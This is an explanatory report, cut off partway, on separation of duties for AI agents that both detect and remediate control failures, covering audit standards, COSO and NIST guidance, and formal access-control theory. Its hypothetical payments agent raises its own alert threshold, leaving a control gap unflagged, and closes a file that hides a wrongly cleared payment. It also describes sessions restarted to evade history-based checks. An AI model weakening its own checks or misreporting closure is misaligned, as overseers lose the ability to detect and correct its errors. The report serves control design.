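# Separation of duties when one AI agent both detects and remediates control failures

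## What separation of duties means and how a detect-and-repair agent departs from it

Separation of duties (SoD), which accountants also call segregation of duties, is the rule that no single actor may hold two functions that together would let it cause and hide an error or a fraud. The practice existed in Hellenistic Egypt, where one set of officials collected taxes and another supervised them. Banks apply it today as "maker-checker", where one employee enters a payment and another releases it. Developers now build AI agents that watch an organisation's systems for broken safeguards, decide how serious each failure is, fix it and report it fixed. Such an agent does alone the work that the rule would divide among several people, and it is unclear whether the rule should apply to it.

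### Controls and how they fail

SoD is one part of internal control. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control standards for federal agencies, which it adapts from a framework by COSO, a private-sector committee. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) defines internal control as a process through which an organisation's overseers, managers and staff obtain reasonable assurance that it will meet its objectives. The assurance is never absolute, because people make mistakes, managers override rules and employees collude.

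A control is a procedure or system setting meant to prevent, detect or correct errors and fraud. Preventive controls, such as requiring a manager to approve large transactions, act before the event. Detective controls find the problem afterwards, for instance by comparing the accounts with the bank statement. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Types and Functions of Internal Controls* adds corrective controls, which fix the problems that detective controls find. For example, an accountant adjusts a wrong entry, or a manager redesigns a procedure that failed its review.

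GAO has no separate class for corrective controls. It defines a detective control as one that discovers an unwanted event and corrects it in time, and says the value of detection depends on how promptly the correction follows. This definition combines finding and fixing in one control, but it covers only what the control achieves. It does not specify who performs each part, so it leaves open whether a single agent should do both.

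A control failure is a control that is missing, switched off or not working as designed. Auditors classify these failures as deficiencies in design or in operation. McGraw Hill's auditing glossary, *key terms*, defines a deficiency in design as a necessary control that is missing or could not work as built. A deficiency in operation means that a sound control does not run as designed, or that the person running it lacks the authority or qualifications. A control can therefore fail even when every decision it produced was right, because the wrong person made the decisions.

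Remediation includes both repairing the failed control and undoing the harm done while it was down. Restoring a setting takes seconds, but working out what went wrong in the meantime, and which of it needs reversing, can take much longer and calls for judgement. For audit findings, GAO treats remediation as complete only once someone has corrected the deficiency, produced an improvement or demonstrated that the finding does not warrant action. An organisation can therefore close a finding without repairing anything. This is sensible because many findings are trivial, but it relies heavily on whoever demonstrates that no action is needed.

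### Four duties, and why people split them

Four duties are usually considered incompatible: authorisation (approving a transaction), custody (handling the money or goods), recording (keeping the books) and reconciliation (checking the books against reality). The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for local governments, illustrates them with four employees. Robert collects cash from customers and takes it to the bank. Michael checks that each day's deposit arrived in full and on time. Angela keeps the accounting records and can adjust them, and Beth signs cheques and authorises transfers. Robert cannot alter the books, and the other three have no access to customers' payments. If Robert steals some of the cash, the deposit comes up short and Michael has no reason to hide the shortfall.

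Separation of duties lets a second person catch honest errors. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2025) describes the whole arrangement as one employee checking another's work. Separation also deters fraud because, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties*, part of its finance rules, fraud then requires an accomplice. Finding one is risky, since the person approached may refuse and report it.

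Combined duties are dangerous mainly because they allow concealment. The Office of the Washington State Auditor gives two examples. A cashier who can also adjust customers' accounts can steal a payment and then reduce the amount the customer appears to owe, so that no overdue balance reveals the theft. A clerk who both prepares bills and opens the post can overcharge a customer and skim the difference when the cheque arrives. In each case, one duty is enough to steal, and the other hides the theft. Ferroni (2016), in *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, states the principle that no employee or group should be able both to perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud in the normal course of work. Errors can be concealed unintentionally, because someone who misreads an invoice and later checks it will probably misread it again.

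There is less agreement about which duties to split than the list of four suggests. Kobelsky (2014), in *A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties*, found significant differences between the theoretical literature, the textbooks and auditing standards, and what organisations commonly do. Even the Washington illustration does not fully separate duties, since Angela can adjust the records and also reconciles the bank account. Ferroni accepts that one person may hold both custody and recording, provided that somebody independent authorises or verifies the work. An office with one or two employees may be unable to split any duties and have to rely on compensating controls, which are substitute safeguards such as a later review of a sample of transactions. The rule for humans therefore already has exceptions, but nearly all of them keep an independent check.

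### What an agent is and what it can touch

In a January 2026 notice, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave a working definition of an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions (NIST, 2026). Organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight. A system may also contain several sub-agents under one coordinating program, so it is not always obvious whether to count one actor or many.

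An agent differs from older automation because it has discretion. A script that resets a setting whenever it changes needs permission to do only that, and always does it the same way. An agent that repairs control failures has to choose what to do, and needs the access to carry out whatever it chooses. It must read system settings, change logs and transaction records to find the failure and assess the damage, and it must be able to change the settings back. If repair includes undoing harm, it also needs the power to reverse transactions, which in a payment system means moving money. It needs to write to the register where the organisation tracks its findings. Many agents will also have permission to edit the detection rules, because monitoring produces false alarms and somebody has to adjust the rules to reduce them.

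The usual safeguard is to limit access to what the job requires, as the Office of the Washington State Auditor recommends for users of financial software. This safeguard restricts a detect-and-repair agent (one that at least detects, judges and repairs) less than it appears to, because the agent's broad job requires broad access.

A traditional review of duties might pass these permissions because none of them looks like direct access to cash. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, the accounting firm's 2026 guidance for internal auditors, warns that some technical permissions can be as risky as a traditional conflict of duties. Its examples include rerouting approvals, adjusting tolerances, and creating or launching bots. The guidance covers access in general, but a repair agent for payment controls would hold several of these powers by design.

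### Forty payments

A hypothetical company requires a second approval on every payment over $10,000. A configuration change switches the requirement off. Nobody notices for six days, and 40 payments over the limit, totaling more than $400,000, go out on a single approval. The company's agent then finds the gap, reviews the 40 payments and judges 37 of them harmless. It restores the control, reverses the other three payments and closes the finding.

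That short episode contains seven functions, each of which could in principle belong to a different actor.

| Function | What it consists of in the example | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the detection rules | Deciding that a payment over $10,000 with only one approver should raise an alert | Edit the monitoring rules |
| Detect | Finding the 40 payments and tracing them to the changed setting | Read payments, settings and change logs |
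| Judge | Sorting the payments into 37 harmless ones and three to reverse | Read invoices, contracts and supplier records |
| Approve the repair | Deciding that the restoration and the three reversals may go ahead | Authority over changes and reversals |
| Repair | Switching the second approval back on and reversing three payments | Write to the settings and the payment system |
| Verify the repair | Confirming that the control works again and the harm is undone | Read both systems, run a test payment |
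| Keep the record | Writing up the finding and closing it | Write to the findings register |

The agent in the example holds every function from detection to the record, and also the first function if it may tune its own alerts. It also has all four duties on the older list. Reversing a payment gives it a form of custody, writing up the finding is recording, and checking the payments against the approval rule is a kind of reconciliation. Ferroni notes that under some models one person may hold several duties if they concern different assets, but here every duty concerns the same 40 payments.

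Authorisation is the least obvious of the four. The company's rule required a second approver, and for six days there was none. When the agent marks 37 payments as harmless and lets them stand, its decision replaces the missing approvals for a total of more than $370,000. Unless the company has authorised the agent to approve payments of that size, the clean-up itself fits the glossary's description of a deficiency in operation, because someone without the authority has performed the control.

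Suppose the agent misjudged one of the 37 payments it cleared, a $14,800 payment on a duplicate invoice that the company had already paid the month before. The supplier is familiar, the amount is normal and the paperwork matches, so the agent clears it. The repair step leaves the payment alone because it is not among the three marked for reversal. The verification step correctly confirms that the second approval is back on and that the three reversals went through. The record shows that 40 payments were reviewed, 37 were cleared and three were reversed, and that the finding was closed. No new alert follows, since the control now works. The company has lost $14,800, and its file on the incident looks complete. An outside auditor might still catch the error if the audit sample included that payment.

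The opposite mistake would come to light quickly, because a supplier will ask for the money if the agent reverses a payment the company owed. A supplier who has been paid twice has much less reason to call. The company will therefore seldom hear about the errors the agent makes by being too lenient, and a manager who judges the agent by complaints will think it more accurate than it is.

A change to the detection rule is even harder to notice. Suppose that after a run of false alarms, the agent raises the rule's threshold from $10,000 to $25,000. Company policy still requires a second approval above $10,000, but the rule no longer covers payments between the two amounts. If the approval setting fails again and all the affected payments fall in that range, the manager sees no open alerts, just as after a real repair. The missed payments also leave no finding that someone could reopen later,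 as a flagged but misjudged payment would. This can happen without bad intent, since adjusting noisy rules is routine work. The problem arises because the same agent responds to alerts and decides what triggers them.

When people fill these roles, the work normally passes from one person to another. GAO expects staff who spot a control problem to report it to the person responsible for the control and, when appropriate, to at least one level of management above. Management then evaluates the problem and assigns someone to fix it. Each handover takes time, during which more payments may go out on one approval, but it also gives another person a chance to ask why payment number 23 is on the harmless list. An agent that goes from detection to closure by itself avoids these delays, but nobody else gets a chance to question its work before it closes the problem.

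### Three positions

It is unsettled how far SoD applies to AI agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security* that NIST's respondents widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant to AI agents but will need adapting. That view is consistent with at least three positions on SoD.

One option is to separate the functions the same way they are separated for people. The agent that found the 40 payments would then hand them to a different actor to judge, and it would not approve its own repair or close its own finding.

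Another approach lets one agent both detect and repair the failure so that the control is restored quickly, but requires an independent check of the result, including the 37 payments the agent let stand. This resembles the exception Ferroni allows for human staff who combine custody with recording.

The third view treats the agent as an automatic control loop, like a thermostat that both measures the temperature and turns the heating on and off. On this view, separation of duties is a rule for people, who have motives and can find accomplices, and does not apply to a machine that engineers can test as a whole before they switch it on.

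## What control standards and laws say about checking one's own work

The main US and EU regulations and standards on who may check whose work do not cover an AI agent that repairs the control failures it finds. The strict bans on self-review (assessing one's own work) apply to auditors, and the advice that comes closest to describing such an agent is voluntary.

### Rules for auditors

The clearest ban is in the auditor-independence rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When judging whether an accounting firm is independent of a client, the SEC considers whether the firm would be auditing its own work. The rule also bars the firm from selling certain services to a company it audits. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and running the client's internal audit, unless the firm can reasonably conclude that it will not have to audit the results.

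The ban covers the whole firm. If one partner designed a client's payment system, a colleague at the same firm cannot audit it, because a bad result would embarrass the firm. An audit firm that built and ran a detect-and-repair agent for a client's payment controls would therefore probably lose its independence from that client. The client could still run the same agent itself, since the rule does not govern how a company organises its own staff or software.

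Internal auditors usually work for the organisation they examine, and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) gives them a more flexible rule. According to the Chartered IIA, the institute's affiliate in the UK and Ireland, they must recognise and avoid or mitigate actual, potential and perceived impairments to objectivity. The IIA presumes an impairment when an auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An audit department can often fix this by assigning someone else. The IIA also makes managers responsible for repairing the problems that auditors find, and internal auditors then confirm that the repairs were made.

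These are professional standards for internal audit, not law. They do not prohibit an agent owned by the payments department from closing its own findings. But an internal auditor who accepted the agent's closing note as proof of the repair would have difficulty justifying that under the standards.

Audit standards also affect who can usefully test a control after a repair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, lets an external auditor use tests that the company's own people performed, but only after assessing how competent and objective those people are. The auditor should not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are. Someone who has just repaired a control is therefore a poor choice to test it, although the company may still ask that person to. The repaired control must also have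 been running long enough for the auditor to test it. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4* covers a separate, voluntary engagement in which an auditor reports whether a previously reported material weakness still exists. (A material weakness is a deficiency serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed.)

In the example of the 40 payments, the agent's test payment shows only that the restored setting works at that moment. An external auditor would want to see the control stop real payments over a longer period, and evidence from someone other than the agent that repaired it. The company can still mark the finding as closed on the first day, because the audit standards govern the evidence for the auditor's opinion, not the company's own register.

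### Rules for companies and public agencies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of US listed companies to assess internal control over financial reporting every year. SEC rules require them to use a recognised framework, and most choose COSO's *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of 2013. This makes the framework close to binding in practice, although COSO is a private body.

COSO's internal control framework has 17 principles, grouped under five components. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), COSO's application of the framework to AI, reprints the principles. None mentions separation of duties by name, but the explanatory points under principle 10, on choosing control activities, cover it. Under these points, managers should separate incompatible duties, and should choose alternative controls where separation is not practical. A company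 that lets one actor hold incompatible duties can therefore still satisfy the framework if it has a good compensating control. Principle 17 is the most relevant to remediation. It requires an organisation to evaluate deficiencies and report them to the people responsible for correcting them, which implies that different people find and correct deficiencies but does not require it.

US federal agencies have a more explicit rule. They must select their safeguards from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which includes a control titled "Separation of Duties" (AC-5). STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a public index of the catalogue, lists AC-5 for moderate- and high-impact systems, so low-impact systems do not need it.

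AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set up access to match. The organisation decides which duties to list. In its discussion of the control, NIST gives examples, such as keeping the people who administer access control from also administering audit functions. It also advises looking across all systems, because permissions in two different systems can create a conflict. An organisation could still meet the wording of AC-5 with a short list that leaves out AI agents.

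The next control in the catalogue, AC-6, requires least privilege, meaning no more access than the task needs. It applies to users "or processes acting on behalf of users", so it explicitly covers software, whereas NIST's control on separation of duties mentions only individuals. This difference may be a drafting habit rather than a decision. A stricter version of AC-6 requires explicit authorisation for access to security functions, including setting the parameters for intrusion detection. A security agent that tunes its own alerts would need that authorisation.

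An optional enhancement in NIST's catalogue requires independence between programs that filter information passing between security domains, for instance from a classified network to an open one. It describes redundant filters with different code bases and different supporting libraries, such as two image filters that use libraries from different vendors. Two filters built on the same library would not qualify, because one flaw could defeat both. The enhancement shows that a standard can specify when two pieces of software count as separate checks, although it does not deal with separation of duties or fraud.

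### Guidance written for AI

COSO published its guidance on generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's authoritative frameworks, which go through a formal process, from guidance that helps organisations apply them. The February document is guidance, so a company can ignore its details and still comply with the 2013 framework. The guidance is still the most specific of these texts on AI and separation of duties.

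COSO's central recommendation is to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. For systems that post transactions automatically, COSO also recommends documenting separation-of-duties matrices (tables showing which duties conflict), locking the configuration and requiring several people to approve any change to it. For agents that carry out multi-step tasks, it warns that the agent's routing decisions can create conflicts. A table of employees' permissions would miss these conflicts because they arise only when the agent picks a reviewer. COSO therefore recommends simulating routing changes before they go live and auditing the results afterwards.

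COSO calls it ironic that monitoring systems themselves need monitoring. It recommends dual control over updates to detection logic, expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts, regular tests against past data, and reviews of the quality of closed cases. In the payments example, dual control would have prevented the agent from raising its alert threshold from $10,000 to $25,000 without a second approver, and a review of closed cases might have caught the $14,800 duplicate if the reviewer happened to pick that payment.

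COSO recommends a remediation log that records each issue, its root cause, the corrective action and the results of follow-up tests. It also suggests a playbook that matches common AI failures to corrective actions agreed in advance. Its example closest to self-repair is an expense-monitoring model that triggers its own retraining when too many of its alerts are wrong or when it misses too many real problems. People then test the new version side by side with the old one, and the control owner and the reviewers must sign off before it goes live.

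People also decide on the repairs in COSO's three longer case studies. After a software update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, the legal team rolled the update back within 24 hours. After an accounting model failed to record an expense, the team added alerts and a review by the controller. In the third case, a writing assistant leaked internal information into draft emails. The software around it flags risky text and suggests changes to the filters. COSO gives no example of an agent that finds a failure, fixes it and closes the issue.

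COSO accepts "human or automated" steps for independently validating AI-related changes, so the reviewer does not always have to be a person. It also suggests comparing outputs across independent AI models. If managers approve an entry after looking only at the AI's output, COSO treats the company as relying on the AI, and the company must then keep the prompt, the configuration, the model version and enough evidence to support the control. If the control owner redoes the matching for all or a sample of the items, COSO does not count this as reliance. By that definition, a manager who clicks "approve" after reading only the agent's summary of the 37 harmless payments adds no independent evidence.

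US banks used to have a firmer norm for checking models. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve stated that validation should generally be done by people who did not develop or use the model and had no stake in the result. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter on April 17, 2026. Two other banking agencies issued the same text, and one of them, the OCC, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it was rescinding the earlier guidance.

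The Federal Reserve kept the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and have enough independence and standing to get it changed. But it now holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. A bank could read this as permission to place validators closer to developers, provided the validators remain objective. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

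The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores payments for fraud risk, but not an AI agent that scores the same payments, reverses some of them and closes the case. The Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for such tools through their own risk management.

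### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires two people to check an AI system's output only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 5). An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

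The explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* page allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. The rule therefore adds a second checker without fully separating the operator from the checkers.

It is also not yet in force. A 2026 EU amending regulation postponed the requirements for this class of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to meet them only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring their high-risk systems into compliance by August 2, 2030.

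Other parts of Article 14 require that people be able to monitor every high-risk system, override its output and stop it. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override itself. Such constraints would be sensible for an agent that edits its own detection rules. But an agent that only repairs payment controls is unlikely to be high-risk under the Act, so a company that adopted them would probably do so by choice.

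### Whether a program can hold a duty

Most of these texts assume that duties belong to people. The traditional reasoning is that a program does only what somebody wrote it to do, has no authority of its own, gains nothing from fraud, and cannot be dismissed or prosecuted. On this view, a payment system can both match invoices and post them without a conflict, but a conflict arises if one employee can change the program, approve the change and use the result. Separation therefore applies to the people who build, approve and operate software. COSO still takes this approach to much of generative AI, treating models and their settings as configuration items that need access limits, separated duties and documented approval of changes.

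The approach works well for a simple script, because a reviewer can read and test it, so approving the code amounts to approving everything it will later do. Approval covers much less when the software is an agent that exercises judgement. The people who approved the agent's release approved a model, some instructions and a set of permissions. The agent decided later, from the paperwork for that payment, that the $14,800 duplicate was harmless. Even if separate teams had built, approved and operated the agent, nobody would have given a second opinion on the payment before the agent closed the file.

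A defender of the traditional view could point to testing, which fills only part of this gap. The company can run the agent on several hundred past payments for which it knows the right answers and approve the agent only if it makes few mistakes, much as companies approve statistical models. But such a test gives an average error rate and cannot show which of the 37 cleared payments is wrong. The average may also go out of date. COSO points out that changes in data and vendor updates can alter performance, sometimes without visible notice.

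If an agent has no duties of its own, as the traditional view holds, then its actions must count as the work of whoever it acts for. Suppose company policy forbids a payments manager to judge, reverse and reconcile the same payments. The manager should not be able to do all three through an agent either, and two agents working for the same manager should count as one actor. On this reading, an agent that both detects and repairs failures can break the existing rule without any new law. NIST does not draw this conclusion in AC-5, but its phrase about processes acting on behalf of users suggests it, and this seems the most natural way to apply a rule about individuals to software.

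Even giving agents different owners may not separate duties enough if the agents run on the same model. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that multi-agent workflows can combine traditionally separate roles into a single process, and that a shared model makes this worse because one flaw can affect every agent at once. A team of people would bring different perspectives. KPMG adds that an agent may accept another agent's wrong output because checking it is not part of its task.

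KPMG sells advice on this kind of problem, so it benefits when companies worry about it, and its four-page document contains no incidents or measurements. The argument is still plausible, and it resembles the reason for building security filters from different code. Experiments are needed to show how often two sessions of one model make the same mistake.

### Gaps for an agent that repairs what it finds

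The binding rules leave the design of a detect-and-repair agent almost entirely to the company. COSO's guidance covers more of the seven functions, but its recommendations are spread across different types of AI system, and none fully settles what to do when one agent both detects and repairs failures.

| Function | What COSO recommends | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Set the detection rules | Dual control over updates | Whether an agent can be one of the two controllers |
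| Detect | Regular tests of accuracy against past data | Who runs the tests |
| Judge | Qualified reviewers for material outputs | How many cleared cases to re-examine |
| Approve the repair | Several approvals for configuration changes | Whether restoring an approved setting counts as a change |
| Repair | A playbook of agreed corrective actions | Whether the agent that found the failure may choose the action and carry it out |
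| Verify the repair | Follow-up tests | Whether the repairer may run them |
| Keep the record | A remediation log with sign-off by the owner | Whether the repairer may write the entries |

Whether restoring a setting counts as a change matters most in the first minutes after detection. If it does, the agent must wait for several people to agree before switching the second approval back on, while more payments go out on one approval. A company could reasonably treat that step as already approved, because it only returns the system to a state that managers chose. That reasoning does not extend to reversing the three payments, because each reversal is a new transaction that managers have never considered. Clearing the other 37 changes no system, so a rule that covers only changes would not apply to the decision that let the duplicate through.

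## Conflict matrices and the formal theory of separation

COSO advises companies to document which duties conflict but leaves them to work out the conflicts in their own systems. The usual tool is a conflict matrix, a table that compares functions in pairs and marks the pairs no single actor may hold. The matrix is useful, but a group of AI agents can pass every check in it and still effectively be one actor. Computer security research, much of it older than AI agents, explains how this happens.

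### Building the table

In *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, Ferroni (2022) builds a matrix in five steps. The analyst identifies the actors in a process, lists their activities, and labels each activity as authorisation, recording, custody or verification. A spreadsheet then compares every pair of activities and marks those whose labels differ. Finally, the company changes the process or adds a safeguard wherever one actor has both activities in a marked pair and the combination creates a real risk.

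That last step takes judgement. In Ferroni's purchasing example, the spreadsheet marks a conflict because the purchasing department both approves purchase requests and issues the orders. Ferroni accepts this because requests and orders are different assets. But the department also sends the orders to suppliers with nobody else involved, so Ferroni suggests that the person who wanted the goods sign off each order, or that an independent auditor check the orders.

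Marking every difference produces long lists. A project that Ferroni described in 2016 found more than 80 potential conflicts. BDO recommends ranking conflicts by materiality, exposure to fraud, transaction volume and effect on operations. For a repair agent, it is natural to rank them by how much harm one holder of both functions could cause and then hide.

The analyst must also find out what each actor can actually do. Ferroni's 2016 project compared the permissions systems had granted with the written procedures, and a mismatch meant either excess access or an out-of-date description. With AI agents the two can differ widely. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenCode, a coding assistant with a planning mode that blocks ordinary file editing. The planning agent still had access to the command line, through which it could change the same files. Of the 599 sensitive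 outcomes the paper listed, such as deleting a file outside the project, the assistant could bring about the same 537 on its own in planning mode as in building mode. A matrix based on the names of the modes would have suggested a separation that did not exist.

### The 21 pairs

Seven functions make 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2), since the order within a pair does not matter. None of the standards discussed above contains ratings for these pairs. The ratings below are original to this report and apply to the example of the 40 payments. A company with different systems could reasonably change some of them.

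The conflict between two functions is serious if someone holding both could cause harm and also remove or falsify the evidence. It is moderate if another actor's ordinary work would probably expose the problem, and low if holding both functions is hardly more dangerous than holding one.

| | Detect | Judge | Approve | Repair | Verify | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | Moderate | Serious | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Moderate |
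| Detect | | Moderate | Low | Serious | Moderate | Low |
| Judge | | | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Approve | | | | Serious | Moderate | Moderate |
| Repair | | | | | Serious | Serious |
| Verify | | | | | | Low |

Ten pairs are serious, for these reasons:

| Serious pair | What one holder could do |
|---|---|
| Set rules and judge | Wrongly clear a type of payment, then narrow the rule so that this type never raises an alert again |
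| Set rules and repair | Leave a control broken and switch off the alert that would reveal it |
| Set rules and verify | Pass a failed repair, then loosen the rule until no alert contradicts the result |
| Detect and repair | Break one control while repairing another, and not report it |
| Judge and repair | Reverse the wrong payment, then rate the damage as harmless |
| Judge and verify | Clear a bad payment, then confirm the decision on review |
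| Judge and record | Clear a bad payment, then describe it in the file so that nobody reopens it |
| Approve and repair | Make an improper reversal and supply the approval that makes it look proper |
| Repair and verify | Botch a repair and certify that it works |
| Repair and record | Redirect the money from a reversed payment and record that it came back |

Repair conflicts seriously with all six other functions, because it is the function that moves money and changes the control. An agent that only detects, judges and repairs holds two pairs of functions that conflict seriously. The agent in the payments example holds seven such pairs, or all ten if it is also allowed to tune its own alerts.

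Setting the rules, judging, repairing and verifying all conflict seriously with one another, so a company needs at least four actors to satisfy this matrix. Four are enough if a manager sets the detection rules, one agent detects and judges, a second repairs, and a third approves, verifies and keeps the record. The conflicts between functions that share an actor are then all moderate or low.

The moderate ratings are the most debatable. If one actor judges the payments and approves the reversals, nobody else reviews the decision before money moves. That would be serious if suppliers did not complain about wrongful reversals. The combination of approving and verifying could also be rated higher, because the approver may be reluctant to report that an approved repair failed. However, Ferroni notes that organisations often give both duties to the same authority. An actor that both detects and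 judges could leave an awkward payment off the list, but a separate judge would not have seen that payment either.

### Two keys and the Clark-Wilson model

The formal theory began with the idea that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different parties can hold the keys, so no single accident or dishonest holder can open it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) credited this observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham and listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for designing secure systems. The parties could be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so this version of the rule covered software from the start.

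In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a security model for commercial data with two main mechanisms. Well-formed transactions let users change protected data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent with each other, and separation of duty keeps the records consistent with the world. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) explains that whoever certifies a procedure in this model may not run it. But the model did not record who certified each procedure, so an administrator had to remember and enforce that rule by hand. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for some operations at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

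Clark and Wilson needed separation because a computer usually cannot observe the goods and people its records describe. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri repeat their example of a purchase in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. It has four steps: placing the order, matching the invoice, confirming delivery and authorising payment. When different people perform these steps, an employee who invents an order has to get it past someone who knows whether the goods arrived.

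The same limitation applies to the $14,800 duplicate. The agent can confirm that the approval setting is on, but it cannot tell from matching paperwork alone whether the supplier delivered once or twice. A second agent reading the same paperwork could not tell either. A useful second check would use other evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery records or the previous month's payments.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

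Under static separation, no actor may ever hold two conflicting roles, so an agent permitted to judge payments could never verify any. Simon and Zurko considered this too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to fill both roles. The objection is weaker for software, since a company can set up another agent more easily than it can hire another clerk.

Static separation can also fail when permissions change over time. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses his permission to order, and then receives permission to authorise payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now authorise payment for his own order. A company would create the same problem by reassigning its repair agent to verification while some of that agent's repairs were still unchecked.

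Dynamic separation lets an actor hold conflicting roles but restricts their use. The simplest version forbids the actor to activate both at once. Li and colleagues argue that this does not enforce separation at all, because a user can start the task in one role, end the session, and finish it in the other role. An AI agent could do the same quickly, since it can start a new session in seconds.

A stricter version, object-based separation, applies to each item instead of each session. An agent that judged payment 23 may not also verify it, but may verify payment 24. Simon and Zurko credit this version to Nash and Poland, who studied a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. The product enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but it failed the Clark-Wilson rules.

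Simon and Zurko also describe operational separation, under which one actor's roles may not together cover every action in a business task. In history-based separation, which combines the two ideas, an actor may have permission for every step of a task but may not perform them all on the same item. To enforce this, the system records which actor performed which action on which item. A policy can also require an order, for example that approval come only after somebody has filled in the request.

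History-based separation suits a company with few agents, because two agents can check each other's work on different payments. But the definition only stops one actor from performing every duty on the same payment. One agent could handle detection, judgment, approval, repair and recording for a payment and still comply, provided somebody else verified it. The company would also have to separate, on each payment, the pairs of duties that the matrix marks as serious conflicts.

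It would also need to define what counts as the same actor. If the log treats every session as a new actor, a restarted agent begins with no history. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the login identities that belong to one user, so that the rule separates users and not just their accounts. Items raise a similar problem. Ferroni warns that two seemingly different assets may turn out to be the same. For example, a duplicate invoice leads to two payments for a single debt.

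### The k-actor rule

A matrix looks at one actor at a time. Li and colleagues define a more general rule that also covers groups. Suppose a sensitive task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ. For some number k between 2 and n, no group of k − 1 actors may together hold all n permissions. In symbols, for every choice of actors u₁ to uₖ₋₁:

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

Setting k = 2 gives the familiar rule that nobody may be able to complete the task alone.

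Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with the four-step purchase. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, Bob can place orders and match invoices, and Carl can place orders. The company requires at least two people for ordering and paying, and at least three for the whole purchase. Nobody can both order and pay, so the company meets the first requirement. But Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, so it does not meet the second.

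Li and colleagues proved that checking the k-actor rule is coNP-complete. It is easy to confirm that a given group of actors violates the rule, but no known method settles every case quickly. The proof shows that the check is at least as hard as set covering, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets, here each actor's permissions, can together cover a whole collection. With 1,000 actors and k = 5, a simple search has to consider about 41 billion groups of four. The case k = 2 is easy because software can examine each actor separately, and an analyst can check every group by hand in a pipeline with four or five agents.

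Another of their results applies more directly to conflict matrices. Companies usually enforce separation by declaring certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, and software can quickly check that nobody holds a forbidden pair. Determining whether the list of forbidden pairs is sufficient is much harder. This problem is also coNP-complete, even for the simplest goal, that no one person can complete the task. Whether the list is sufficient depends on which permissions each role contains. If one role contains every permission the task needs, no list of forbidden pairs helps, because anyone with that role can complete the task alone.

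Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that checking safety in a newer model, next-generation access control, is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their improved algorithm ran close to its worst case on realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes. These complexity results describe only the worst case, however, and Li and colleagues note that their problem about pairs translates into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist.

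The seven-function matrix avoids the difficulty because it is small and contains four functions that all conflict with one another. If no actor performs both functions in a serious pair, the full cycle requires at least four actors. This holds only if each permission serves a single function. Li and colleagues likewise assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, but OpenCode's command line shows how easily that assumption can fail.

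### Three designs for the same clean-up

Suppose a manager sets the detection rules, and the company considers three ways to handle the other six functions.

In the simplest design, one agent performs all six. It holds seven serious pairs and can complete the whole clean-up alone.

The company could instead build three agents with separate credentials. A finder detects and judges, a fixer repairs, and a checker approves, verifies and keeps the record. The fixer needs the checker's approval to reverse a payment, and the checker cannot reverse payments itself. No agent holds a seriously conflicting pair of functions, and all three must take part to complete the six functions. The agents could still miss the duplicate, so the checker's instructions have to cover the 37 payments that the finder cleared as well as the repair.

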